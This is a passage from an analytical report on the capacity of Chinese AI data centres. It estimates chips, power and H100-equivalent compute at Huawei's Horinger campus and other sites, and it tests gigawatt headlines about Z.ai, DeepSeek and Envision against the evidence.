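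McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although its specifications suggest 76%. At 60%, a gigawatt site of 910Cs would do the work of roughly 280,000 to 320,000 H100s. Losses across thousands of connected chips could reduce this further.

### Working out which chips are inside

Chinese operators rarely disclose their chips, so analysts infer the type from who runs the site and when it opened. Epoch AI estimates which chips each company was buying over time and assumes they start running one quarter after they are sold. Cottier and Bye allow four months for Huawei chips. By that rule, only Huawei chips sold by the end of March could have been running by the end of July, so later production cannot explain a claim made in July.

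Identifying the chips is fairly easy at Horinger, because Huawei makes them and runs the campus, but harder at Bayin. Epoch AI's dates for Bayin's four running buildings fall between July and December 2025. Assuming a four-month lag between sale and operation, their chips were sold between March and August. Huawei was then producing 910Cs in large numbers, and the United States had blocked further sales of the H20 in April, so the 910C is a sensible guess for Bayin.

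This estimate could still be wrong, because ByteDance may not own the chips and it buys from several makers. Epoch AI's sales database cites reports that ByteDance bought about 20,000 chips from Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, in 2024. If the assumed fit-out time is wrong, the estimate also uses the wrong sales period. A company could also have bought H20s before the ban and installed them months later. If Bayin's 221 MW powered H20s, the campus would have about 42,000 H100e instead of 108,000.

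### The same gigawatt with other chips

The H20 figure comes from Alibaba's Zhangbei site, where Epoch AI estimates 32,000 H100e on 169 MW. Each H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so that is about 213,000 chips using 0.79 kW each.

Among the banned Nvidia chips, an H100 needs about 1.22 kW of IT power including overheads (700 W × 1.53 × 1.14). The newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, are each worth about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e). Cottier and Bye say that Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's 81,000 H100e, which is about 1.13 million H100e, or 450,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW, which works out to about 2.1 kW per Blackwell chip.

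The table shows what a site with 1 GW of facility power would need in each case (own calculation).

| Chip | Chips needed | Computing power | Estimated supply in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 460,000–540,000 | 350,000–410,000 H100e | 907,000 chips by March 2026 |
| Nvidia H20 | 900,000–1,050,000 | 135,000–158,000 H100e | 1.5 million chips |
| Smuggled H100 | 590,000–680,000 | 590,000–680,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e of all smuggled types |
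| Smuggled Blackwell | 340,000–400,000 | 860,000–1,000,000 H100e | The same 452,000 H100e |

Two sites that truthfully claim a gigawatt could therefore differ in computing power by a factor of six or seven. The H20 site would need 60–70% of all the H20s China legally bought.

The estimate for smuggled chips comes from ChinaTalk and is very rough, ranging from 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e. For 2024 it uses an estimate of 140,000 chips from CNAS, an American think tank. For 2025 it uses the median of 312,000 H100e from a simulation run 200,000 times with random values from plausible ranges. That median was 240,000 until news broke of an alleged $2.6 billion smuggling plot by executives of Supermicro, a server maker. The former American officials quoted in Bloomberg's Xinjiang investigation had put the number of banned chips in China at only about 25,000.

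By ChinaTalk's median estimate, China doesn't have enough smuggled chips to fill a single gigawatt site. At the top of the estimated range it would have enough, but someone would have to gather most of them in one place and run them without Nvidia's support.

Legal imports could change the answer much more. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which is roughly as fast as the H100. McGuire considers a scenario in which China receives three million of them in 2026. At 1.22 kW each, they could fill four or five sites that each have a gigawatt of facility power. ChinaTalk left H200s out of its count because it couldn't confirm any orders.

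Among other Chinese chips, ChinaTalk counts about 470,000 from Alibaba, 200,000 from Baidu, 170,000 from Cambricon and 160,000 from Hygon, with smaller numbers from five other makers. The total is about 1.2 million chips, but they are slow and amount to only 204,000 H100e. If each needed 0.8 kW, like an H20, together they would use about 960 MW of IT power. A company could in principle fill a gigawatt site with them, but it would need nearly every chip these nine makers had sold.

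### How analysts estimate Huawei's output

Huawei doesn't publish its Ascend sales, so Epoch AI's database combines the estimates of other analysts. For 2025 these ranged from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to SemiAnalysis's 805,000. The investment firm Bernstein estimated 700,000. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail, and suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

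SemiAnalysis based its figure on the supply of parts. A 910C contains two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in breach of export controls. They also count 13 million foreign HBM stacks that reached China, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped seven million of those stacks in the month between the United States announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them.

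Reports often confuse dies with chips. The Japan Times carried a Bloomberg story that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips. The 910Cs alone would use 1.2 million of those dies, at two dies each, so 1.6 million dies would make far fewer than 1.6 million chips. Gulf News' version of the story, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, adds that the projection included dies already in stock and Huawei's own estimates of how many would work.

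McGuire may have made a different mistake with the same kind of data. He says SemiAnalysis expected 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. In their article, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 for 2025, and expected 250,000 to 300,000 to be made with Chinese-made memory in 2026. McGuire might have used an earlier estimate, but his low figure for 2025 shouldn't count as separate support for the Commerce Department's figure.

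### Memory is scarcer than silicon

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's logic dies now that TSMC can't. Estimates of its capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to process 45,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into dies) a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts China's total output at fewer than 20,000, with a target of 100,000 within one or two years.

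Even the lower figure would allow a lot of AI chips. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size (665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI's study). If only 30% of them work, which is an assumption rather than a reported yield, each wafer provides 24 usable dies. Half a million 910Cs, at two dies each, would then take about 42,000 wafers (1,000,000 ÷ 24), or roughly two months of the country's output at 20,000 wafers a month. Huawei can't have all of that output, because SMIC also makes phone processors and chips for other companies. Still, wafer supply alone wouldn't rule out a gigawatt site.

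HBM is much harder to get. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought the silicon would allow Huawei to make more than five million if memory weren't a limit, but that figure isn't a production forecast.

Epoch AI's study of Huawei has a much higher estimate for 2026, 1.5 million Ascends worth 880,000 H100e. It divides them by memory source:

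- 750,000 950PRs, which use slower memory instead of HBM
- 430,000 910Cs, using leftover Samsung memory and HBM smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 950DTs, using HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC
- 80,000 950DTs, using smuggled HBM

The two forecasts nearly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM could support. Most of the difference between them comes from the 950PR, which Huawei designed for the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the user's text, because that stage depends less on memory bandwidth. That makes the 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's 2026 chips, a poor choice for a site that claims to train leading models. The other 750,000 chips would be enough for one full gigawatt site, but not two, if they used about as much power as 910Cs.

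The 950DT figure is the most doubtful part of the estimate. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November and that Huawei hadn't named the source of its HBM. If Chinese makers supplied less than Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would need memory from other sources to make 320,000 950DTs this year. DeepSeek's reported plan for at least 160,000 950DTs would take at least half of these and, according to TechNode (2026), fill only part of its site.

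### The higher estimates

McGuire gives the highest figure for Huawei's output in 2026, two million chips. His main estimate is one million, which he doubled to test whether Huawei could compete with Nvidia even under generous assumptions. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million has better support, because it is close to the sum of the separate memory supplies and the Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship that many.

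DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts 2.123 million chips for all Chinese makers combined. Huawei's share is more than half, or at least 1.06 million. Adding Cambricon's reported target of 500,000 to Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million for Huawei gives about two million, which is close to the DIGITIMES total.

These are also production forecasts, and Tom's Hardware reports that even 750,000 950PRs would fall short of demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it couldn't keep up with demand for Ascends.

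### How many gigawatts China could fill

The same estimates give a rough limit for the whole country (own calculation). The last line assumes 0.8 kW per chip, and the total leaves out Nvidia chips that China bought legally before the H20:

- 910Cs: 907,000 × 1.55 kW = 1.4 GW
- H20s: 1.5 million × 0.79 kW = 1.2 GW
- smuggled chips, if all were H100s: 452,000 × 1.22 kW = 0.55 GW
- 910Bs, an older Huawei chip, and all other Chinese chips: 1.8 million × 0.8 kW = 1.4 GW

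China's main stocks of AI chips in early 2026 could therefore use about 4.6 GW of IT power across all sites in the country. This total could easily be wrong by a gigawatt or more because of the range of estimates for smuggled chips alone. But each full gigawatt site that a company claims would use about a sixth of the total, and the chips at Alibaba's, ByteDance's and Huawei's existing sites are already in use.

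Chip supply would also limit planned projects. Ulanqab's signed projects add up to more than 10 GW of IT power. At 1.55 kW per chip, they would need about 6.5 million 910Cs, more than four years of Huawei's entire output at the rate estimated for 2026.

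## What did a close study of Huawei's Horinger campus find?

Huawei's Horinger campus was using about 170 MW of IT power capacity for AI by August 2026, according to a study that Cottier and Bye published in November. They estimate its computing power at 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's. They couldn't see the chips or read the electricity meter, so both numbers depend on indirect observations and assumptions. They are least certain about when each building started running and how many of its racks are full.

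### Four buildings with dense cooling

Huawei began clearing land for three zones, called West, South and North, in October 2023. Satellite images show that the data centres replaced villages there. All three zones have nearly identical three-storey buildings, so an analyst can't tell from their size or shape which ones hold AI chips.

The cooling equipment on the roofs is more informative. Cottier and Bye compared two buildings in the North zone with two in the South zone in an image from 18 August 2026. One North building had three cooling towers and several small air-cooled chillers, and the other had no visible cooling equipment. The South buildings had many more of both types. Modern AI servers tend to need over ten times the industry average power for the same space, and therefore more cooling, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and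 left it out.

This seems reasonable, because Huawei would have little reason to hide its cooling equipment, as some companies do, in one zone when the same kind of building has rooftop cooling towers in the other two. Huawei could still convert the North zone later. Epoch AI notes that Building 4, in the South zone, lacked several of its cooling towers in February 2025 and got them afterwards.

That left Buildings 1 and 2 in the West zone and Buildings 4 and 5 in the South. Epoch AI's cooling model estimates their combined IT power at 286 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the four buildings would need about 400 MW of facility power.

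The study treats all of this capacity as AI capacity. Huawei's documents partly support that, because they describe the campus as equipped with "hypernode" servers, which are mainly for training and running large models. But Cottier and Bye say the campus probably serves a variety of customers. If part of a building holds ordinary cloud servers, the AI estimate is too high.

### Which buildings were running

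The evidence is strongest for Building 1, because two images nine months apart show activity. Some of its cooling fans were spinning on 11 June 2025, and there was water vapour above some of its towers on 5 March 2026. Building 4 had spinning fans and parked cars on 12 May 2026. Building 5 looked complete on 18 August, and some of its fans were spinning.

Building 2 had shown no sign of operation. The local government called the building's September completion filing "a critical step toward the project's entry into operation", which implies the building wasn't yet running. Epoch AI expects it to start on about 22 December, allowing the usual three months for fit-out.

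That three-month rule has a poor record at Horinger. The study seems to have drawn no detailed public criticism, but Epoch AI has made a large correction to its own earlier figures. Globaïa's copy of the database from 4 September 2026 shows the entry as it was when Epoch AI used the rule for all four buildings.

| Building | Start date in September's version | Start date in November's version | Difference |
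|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 June 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 10 days |
| 4 | 1 July 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 10 months |
| 2 | 1 February 2026 | 22 December 2026 (projected) | Nearly 11 months |
| 5 | 1 July 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 7 weeks |

Buildings 1, 4 and 5 may have started somewhat before the images used to set their new dates. But most of the ten-month difference for Building 4 is probably real, because it still had a crane over it and no visible vapour in March 2026, eight months after its supposed start.

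In September, Epoch AI listed four running buildings with 242 MW and 117,000 H100e. Two months later it listed three with 170 MW and 81,000 H100e, a fall of about 30% in both measures. Part of the fall came from lower power estimates for each building, and the rest came from no longer counting Building 2.

The correction also matters for VNET's Bayin campus, where every start date still depends on the three-month rule. If Bayin's fourth building was as late as Building 4 at Horinger, it started in about October 2026 rather than December 2025. The campus could have all 221 MW running today, but an article about its capacity in early 2026 might have been badly wrong.

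Building 5 accounts for 83 of the 170 MW, almost as much as Buildings 1 and 4 together, so it deserves more attention than the others. It isn't clear why it would have about twice the capacity of nearly identical buildings. The evidence that it was running comes from a single image, and the fans could have been turning in a test.

Epoch AI has been more cautious about similar evidence at two of Meta's American sites. At Eagle Mountain, Utah, it saw a few fans turning in September 2025, concluded that Meta was still testing the buildings, and counted them as operational 90 days later. At Huntsville, Alabama, it allowed 30 days. Construction was still visible at both sites, which partly justifies the extra caution. If Building 5 was only being tested in August, the campus had 87 MW and 41,000 H100e running then. Building 5 would probably have started operating by now even with a 90-day delay.

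### The reduction for empty racks

Some of the racks in these buildings may be empty, so Epoch AI multiplies its cooling-based estimates for Horinger by about 76%, the reported rack occupancy rate for Horinger New Area, the district around the campus:

- four buildings: 286 MW × 0.76 = 217 MW (Epoch AI lists 216 MW)
- without Building 2: 216 MW − 46 MW = 170 MW
- the same three buildings with every rack full: 170 MW ÷ 0.76 = 224 MW

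The 170 MW is an estimate of the capacity Huawei has filled, while the operational capacity of the three buildings is about 224 MW.

A district-wide rate is weak evidence of how full the AI halls are. China Daily reports that the district also has projects from China Mobile, China Telecom and the China Meteorological Administration, so the average probably includes many ordinary servers. The rate also measures racks rather than power. An AI rack can use ten times as much power as an ordinary one, so the district could have 76% of its racks in use whether its AI halls were full or half empty.

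There are good reasons to think Huawei's occupancy is higher. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, and Huawei makes its own, so it doesn't have to compete with other buyers for chips to fill its buildings. Everlyn and colleagues, writing before the study came out, call the idea that Chinese data centres are empty one of "two lazy assumptions" about the market. But they are objecting to claims about the whole country, which is little evidence about a particular building in Horinger.

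There are other reasons to expect a lower rate. Huawei has promised chips to many customers and may supply them first. Building 5 was new in August, while other data centres in the district may have had years to fill up.

The effect on the result is large (own calculation):

- every rack full: 224 MW and 107,000 H100e
- half the racks full: 112 MW and 53,000 H100e

The reduction also distorts the comparison with Bayin. Epoch AI's entry for that campus mentions no allowance for empty racks, so its figures of 221 MW and 108,000 H100e appear to assume full buildings. With full buildings, Horinger has almost the same capacity, at 224 MW and 107,000 H100e. Applying the 76% to both sites gives about 170 MW each. A ranking that puts Bayin well ahead of Horinger would therefore reflect a difference in method, and the two campuses may not differ in size.

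### The estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents

Building 1 was running by June 2025. If chips start operating four months after they are sold, its chips would have been sold in February or earlier, when the older 910B was still a significant part of Huawei's output. Cottier and Bye therefore assume that Building 1 has mostly 910Cs and some 910Bs, and that the other buildings have only 910Cs.

The estimate for the three running buildings is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs account for about 80,000 of the 81,000 H100e total.

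The study estimates a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000 H100e. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom. The study's figures for cooling capacity, occupancy rate, power used per chip and the speed of each chip could all be wrong.

It's possible to estimate roughly how much of the width comes from the cooling model. Epoch AI says that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the calculation is as follows (own calculation):

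- whole interval: √(141,000 ÷ 36,000) = a factor of 1.98 either way
- cooling model: a factor of 1.4 at 80% confidence, which is about 1.54 at 90%
- share of the variance from the cooling model: (ln 1.54 ÷ ln 1.98)² = about 40%

The remaining assumptions must account for the other 60%. Occupancy is probably the largest, since going from half full to full doubles the result. The speed of the 910C matters much less, because the estimates in use differ by only about 7%. A higher server overhead could lower the number of chips by about another 13%.

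If the assumed chip type is wrong, the true computing capacity could fall outside the interval. Alibaba's Zhangbei site, where Epoch AI assumes Nvidia H20s, has almost the same IT power as Horinger but only 32,000 H100e. Such an error is unlikely at Horinger because Huawei makes its own chips.

Epoch AI also lists a capital cost of $6.4 billion for Horinger, but this is just the IT power multiplied by its standard $38 million per megawatt. It isn't evidence of what Huawei spent or how many chips it installed.

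### Checking the result against Huawei's sales

Cottier and Bye say that by August Horinger had used 11% of the 907,000 910Cs sold by the end of March. Dividing the rounded figures gives slightly more:

- central estimate: 105,000 ÷ 907,000 = 11.6%
- top of the interval: 141,000 H100e ÷ 0.76 = 186,000 chips, and 186,000 ÷ 907,000 = 20%

A company could plausibly keep 11% or even 20% of its best chips for its own flagship site. The check shows that the estimate is possible, but it can't narrow the interval, because every value in it would pass.

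The sales estimate is itself uncertain. Patel and colleagues' 2025 forecast for the 910C, 653,000 chips, is almost the same as Epoch AI's, but it provides little independent support because Epoch AI relied heavily on their work.

### How far Horinger is behind Colossus 2

Colossus 2 had about 14 times Horinger's computing power when the study came out. The ratio could be from 8 to 31 given the study's interval for Horinger, if the figure for Colossus 2 is treated as exact. If all the racks at Horinger were full, the ratio would be about 11.

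The gap has since widened. Epoch AI's database now lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power, up from 946 MW, and 1.475 million H100e. That makes it the largest known AI data centre in the world by either measure, and the second to pass a gigawatt of IT power after Amazon's New Carlisle campus. The new gap is about 18 times, and most of it comes from the size of the sites (own calculation):

- IT power: 1,246 MW ÷ 170 MW = 7.3 times as much
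- Colossus 2's computing power per megawatt: 1,475,000 ÷ 1,246 = 1,184 H100e
- Horinger's computing power per megawatt: 81,000 ÷ 170 = 476 H100e
- ratio per megawatt: 1,184 ÷ 476 = 2.5 times as much
- total: 7.3 × 2.5 = 18 times as much

Huawei could therefore match Colossus 2's electrical power and still have only 40% of its computing power. Better chips alone wouldn't close the gap either, because Nvidia's latest chips would provide the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s in the same 170 MW.

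Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a 14-fold gap is 3.8 doublings, or about 27 months, so Horinger in August 2026 had roughly as much computing power as the world's largest AI data centre had in mid-2024.

### Plans for 2028 and beyond

Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 351 MW of IT power and 141,000 H100e in February 2028. The projection adds Building 2 and then Building 6, the only new building under construction in August. By coincidence, 141,000 H100e is also the top of the interval for today's computing power.

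The February 2028 date for Building 6 is the average of two estimates. One is based on earlier buildings at Horinger, which took about two years from the start of the building shell to full operation. The other is based on a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus, which took an estimated 550 days. Given the ten-month corrections to Buildings 2 and 4, the date could easily be wrong by several months.

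The number of chips is based on a report that Building 6 can hold 100,000 AI accelerator cards and will use Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumes that these will be 950DTs and again applies the 76% occupancy rate, which gives 76,000 chips. At about 0.5 H100e each, they would add 38,000 H100e, close to the projected 37,000.

Building 6 would add 135 MW, or about 1.8 kW per 950DT chip, compared with 1.5 kW for the chips now at the campus. Each 950DT is also slower than a 910C at 8-bit calculations, so the campus's power would rise by 62% (from 216 to 351 MW) but its computing power by only 36% (from 104,000 to 141,000 H100e). Reporting the expansion in megawatts would therefore make it sound almost twice as large as reporting it in computing power.

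Horinger would still be well short of a gigawatt in 2028, even on generous assumptions. With every rack full, the five buildings would have 462 MW of IT power (351 ÷ 0.76), or about 650 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. If any further buildings took as long as the earlier ones, construction would need to start very soon for them to be running by the end of 2028.

The unconfirmed report of up to 50 buildings describes a much larger campus than the one in the study. The study's four buildings average 71.5 MW of IT power each when full, so about 14 of them would reach a gigawatt and 50 would reach 3.6 GW. Filling all 50 would take about 2.4 million 910Cs at 1.5 kW each, considerably more than all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. In August there was no sign of construction on that scale. According to Epoch AI's notes on the latest image, work on Building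 3 hadn't begun.

### Huawei's campus in Wuhu

Horinger may not be Huawei's largest AI site. After searching China's main data-centre hubs and examining several of the biggest candidates, Cottier and Bye thought only Bayin and Huawei's campus in Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Wuhu is in the eastern province of Anhui, much closer to China's largest cities than Inner Mongolia is.

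If Wuhu has the same number of 910Cs as Horinger, the three sites together have about 350,000, or 39% of those sold by March. This makes comparing the site estimates with sales a stricter test. A few more sites of this size would bring the total close to Huawei's estimated sales, and Epoch AI would then have to lower its estimates for some sites or raise its estimate of sales.

Reports about Wuhu often describe a whole cluster of data centres. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, describes a 760-acre island of rice fields that will hold servers for nearby wealthy cities, as part of a $37 billion effort. Chang and Li, in *China turns farmland into AI powerhouse to rival Stargate*, report that Huawei runs the hub jointly with China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile. A capacity figure for the island could therefore cover four companies' data centres, so an analyst would have to separate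 Huawei's buildings from the rest before comparing them with Horinger.

The nickname also causes confusion. An executive connected to one of the Wuhu project's suppliers called the project the "Stargate of China", but Tan and colleagues use nearly the same name for the data centres in Ulanqab, more than 1,000 km away. Tom's Hardware says that the national effort involves consolidating existing computing resources scattered around the country. If some of Wuhu's servers come from older sites, they will increase the island's total computing capacity without increasing China's.

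## How do three gigawatt headlines hold up?

Analysts could study Horinger closely because they knew where it was and who ran it. They had less information about three better-known claims from the summer of 2026. Almost certainly, none of the three sites was running a gigawatt of servers when the headlines appeared. Envision had delivered 120 MW, and DeepSeek had a plan. Z.ai may have had anything from a few tens of megawatts to a set of large, mostly empty buildings.

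### Z.ai's completed gigawatt

Bloomberg reported on 20 July that Z.ai had finished a 1 GW data centre and was running part of it. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), Bloomberg's unnamed source also said that Z.ai had built or was operating several computing clusters, each with more than 10,000 chips. This account does not place the clusters in the new centre. They could be in several cities, and Z.ai could be renting some of them.

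Other outlets changed the story within a day. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) credits Bloomberg but doesn't mention that Bloomberg's source was unnamed, so it presents the completion as established fact. It also changes "1 GW" to "1GW-class", which could cover a site of 800 MW. *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026), from the Chinese financial portal 中财网, puts at least 10,000 chips inside the new building. This claim is probably a garbled version of Bloomberg's sentence about clusters, although it could have come from a later edition of the story.

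Noqta, a technology site, makes the strongest claims. It calls the centre "the first confirmed case" of a leading AI developer working at this scale on Chinese chips alone, though Z.ai had confirmed nothing. It also says that the centre contains several clusters and that everything there runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. Bloomberg's source didn't name the chip supplier. Tom's Hardware had made a reasonable guess that it was Huawei, because Z.ai reportedly trained its GLM-5.2 model on Ascend chips.

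*智谱AI落地1GW国产算力中心，同步完成对中科加禾的收购*, from the business site 钛媒体, uses the verb 落地, literally "to land". Chinese officials and journalists use it for projects at almost any stage, from a signed agreement to a working factory. A translator has to choose one meaning, and "completed" is the most newsworthy. Here the Chinese text followed an English report of completion, so the word made the claim vaguer. If a local government's announcement used the same word, an English translation could easily exaggerate the project's progress.

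Small details can show that several stories share an origin. 凤凰网科技, 中财网 and Tom's Hardware all say that a gigawatt could supply about 750,000 homes. That is about 1.3 kW per home, which is typical of the United States and far above the Chinese average. A Chinese reporter with separate information would probably have used a different comparison.

There may have been a second source. Chang attributes the news to several people familiar with the matter and calls them interviewees. They also described Z.ai's purchase of a software company, XCore Sigma, and 凤凰网科技's summary of Bloomberg doesn't mention that purchase. But they may have had first-hand knowledge only of the purchase. None of the accounts adds a location, a builder or a date for the data centre.

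### Completed in July, still under construction ten days later

Bloomberg's report on DeepSeek at the end of July makes the word "completed" doubtful. According to 凤凰网科技's account of the report, a 1 GW centre would be far larger than anything a Chinese company was operating, and Z.ai was still building its own 1 GW project.

Both reports can be true. Z.ai may have finished the buildings without filling them, or finished the first part of a campus with a planned capacity of 1 GW. But the second report is hard to reconcile with a gigawatt of working servers. The wording may also have changed in translation, since the Chinese summary is also a retelling.

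The earlier version was still appearing in September, when Outlook Business, an Indian magazine summarising another Bloomberg story, wrote that Z.ai "has completed" a data centre for Chinese processors. The magazine didn't give the data centre's size. The phrase may be Bloomberg's, which would mean its reporters had gone back to their first description. Or the magazine may have added it, perhaps because the writer had seen July's headline and missed the later report.

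### How much Z.ai could have been running

The clusters allow a rough calculation. Epoch AI's figures for VNET's Bayin campus imply about 1.55 kW of IT power for each Ascend 910C (own calculation):

- one cluster: 10,000 × 1.55 kW = 15.5 MW, or about 16 MW
- five clusters: 5 × 15.5 MW = about 78 MW
- IT power of a site with 1 GW of facility power: 714 to 833 MW
- clusters needed to fill it: 714 ÷ 15.5 = 46, or 833 ÷ 15.5 = 54

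If 中财网 is right that the building held about 10,000 chips, it was using around 2% of its capacity. Five clusters of the minimum size would use about a tenth. The source said "more than" 10,000 chips, so the true number could be much higher, but filling the building would take about 46 minimum-size clusters, and "several" would not normally mean that many.

The chips may also not be 910Cs. XCore Sigma's software helps companies use chips from different makers together, so Z.ai may have bought the company because Z.ai has a mixture of chips. At 0.8 kW per chip, which is closer to the power use of slower Chinese designs, 10,000 chips would need only 8 MW.

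A full site would need roughly half a million 910Cs, more than half of all those sold by March. Z.ai can't legally make up any shortfall with Nvidia chips, because the US government put the company on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

Z.ai would also have needed about $18.6 billion to buy servers and networks for 714 MW, based on Epoch AI's standard figure of about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power for this equipment. Chinese servers may cost less per megawatt, but even at half the price, the equipment would cost over $9 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai had raised billions of dollars from share sales and was on course for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. Z.ai could more easily have rented space, or servers as well, in a campus someone else was building. In that case, the gigawatt might be the landlord's total capacity.

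Satellite images can't confirm or refute the claim without a location, and none appears to have been published since July. Construction time provides a weaker check. The fastest American sites took about a year from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power, so builders would have had to clear Z.ai's land by about July 2025. When Cottier and Bye later searched China's main data-centre hubs, they found only two AI sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's 170 MW.

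Z.ai's accounts may be a better place to look. The company is listed in Hong Kong, so it would have to record any purchase of billions of dollars of servers. A long lease should appear as a liability once it begins, and a large contract for future spending should appear among the company's commitments. If the accounts showed only a few hundred million dollars across all these categories, Z.ai could not be paying for anything close to a gigawatt. But service contracts for rented computing are harder to find, because companies may report them as an ordinary running cost.

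The claim that Z.ai had a gigawatt of servers in use in July 2026 is almost certainly false. Bloomberg's source didn't claim this, but many readers will have understood the headline that way. It is fairly likely that Z.ai was using part of a site with a planned capacity of about 1 GW, since Bloomberg is a reputable news organisation and trusted its source enough to publish. Whether all the buildings were finished is much less certain. Bloomberg's own later wording makes it less likely, and an image of the right plot could overturn either view.

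### Envision's 120 megawatts

Envision's Galaxy campus in Ulanqab has a known location, and outsiders have visited it. Most of the confusion comes from how the company and the press described its opening on 6 August 2026.

In June, Envision wrote that Galaxy "is being built" as a gigawatt-scale data centre with a direct supply of renewable electricity. In August, it announced that it had commissioned the campus. In the August release, Envision described the site as "designed to scale to over 2GW" and said the main building could support up to a million AI chips "at full build-out". A careful reader could tell that these large numbers were about the future, but this was much less obvious from the headline, which referred to both commissioning the campus and gigawatt-scale infrastructure.

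State media then dropped some of Envision's conditions. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026), on a regional page of the newspaper's website, says the facility "has" the highest capacity of any single AI data centre for generating tokens, the pieces of text that models produce. Envision had said it would reach an industry-leading level once fully operational. Global Times reports that China's largest AI computing park was "completed and put into operation", though it describes the 2 GW as planned. The main China Daily article a day later is more careful and attributes the "world's largest" claim to Envision.

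The trade press made the clearest error. W.Media's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI infrastructure campus in Inner Mongolia* reports the full plan as already in service. Enerdata, an energy research company, has a similar headline, but its text says that Envision had commissioned only the 120 MW first phase of a planned 2 GW site, and that two Chinese technology companies had already taken that phase. The 120 MW figure, 6% of the plan, comes from a report published on the day of the opening, so anyone writing about the opening could have found it.

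When Tan and colleagues visited in September, the rest of the campus was still a busy construction site. They put the delivered phase at 120 MW and the full campus at up to 800 MW of IT power in four phases, with completion expected by the end of 2027. All four phases are for two internet companies, which they don't name.

Their visit is good evidence of what stood on the site but weaker evidence of its capacity, because they credit Envision as a source for several of their charts and visitors can't measure a building's megawatts by walking through it. The 120 MW figure is still more credible than the 2 GW one, because it is much less flattering to Envision, which would gain nothing by understating what it had delivered.

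*Envision Galaxy Campus*, an entry in the public directory Data Center Map, also lists the site as under construction. It lists the developer as Envision (Ulanqab) Technology Development and the construction area as 130,000 square metres, including a computing centre, a maintenance building and a substation. The construction schedule begins in April 2025, 16 months before the opening. Tan and colleagues say that Envision delivered the first phase within a year, so either work began later than scheduled or they didn't count site preparation.

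### Five capacity figures for one company

At least five capacity figures for Envision are in circulation, and all of them may be accurate descriptions of different things.

| Figure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | First of four phases at Galaxy | Delivered in August 2026 |
| 800 MW | IT power of all four phases | Due by the end of 2027 |
| 2 GW | Galaxy's planned total, according to Envision | Planned |
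| 3 GW | All of Envision's data-centre plans in Inner Mongolia | Planned |
| 5 GW | Envision's worldwide target | Planned for 2030 |

Each figure probably includes the ones above it. A national total that added them up would count the same 120 MW five times.

The difference between 800 MW and 2 GW is the hardest to explain. Cooling and electrical losses account for only part of it (own calculation):

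- 800 MW × 1.2 = 960 MW of facility power
- 800 MW × 1.4 = 1,120 MW of facility power

The lower result is more likely, because Galaxy has no central chillers. The four phases would then total roughly 1 GW of facility power, so Envision's phrase "gigawatt-scale" is fair for the finished campus. That leaves about 1 GW of the 2 GW figure unexplained. Envision may intend to add phases after 2027, or it may have promised the city a larger project than its customers have ordered so far. The 2 GW could also include another kind of capacity, such as the grid connection or the wind farms. The first explanation is the simplest, and it fits Envision's statement that the campus can "scale to" 2 GW.

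### Room for a million chips

The claim about a million AI chips can be tested because it implies a certain amount of power. If Galaxy ran a million chips on the 120 MW delivered so far, each would have 120 watts, including its share of the servers and network. An Nvidia H20, a fairly modest chip, needs about 790 watts on the same basis, so the delivered phase can't run a million of any AI chip used in large data centres.

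It could run a fair number of the best Chinese chips. The same calculation for the later phases shows how much the answer depends on the chip (own calculation). The 1.78 kW figure for the 950DT comes from Epoch AI's projection for Building 6 at Horinger.

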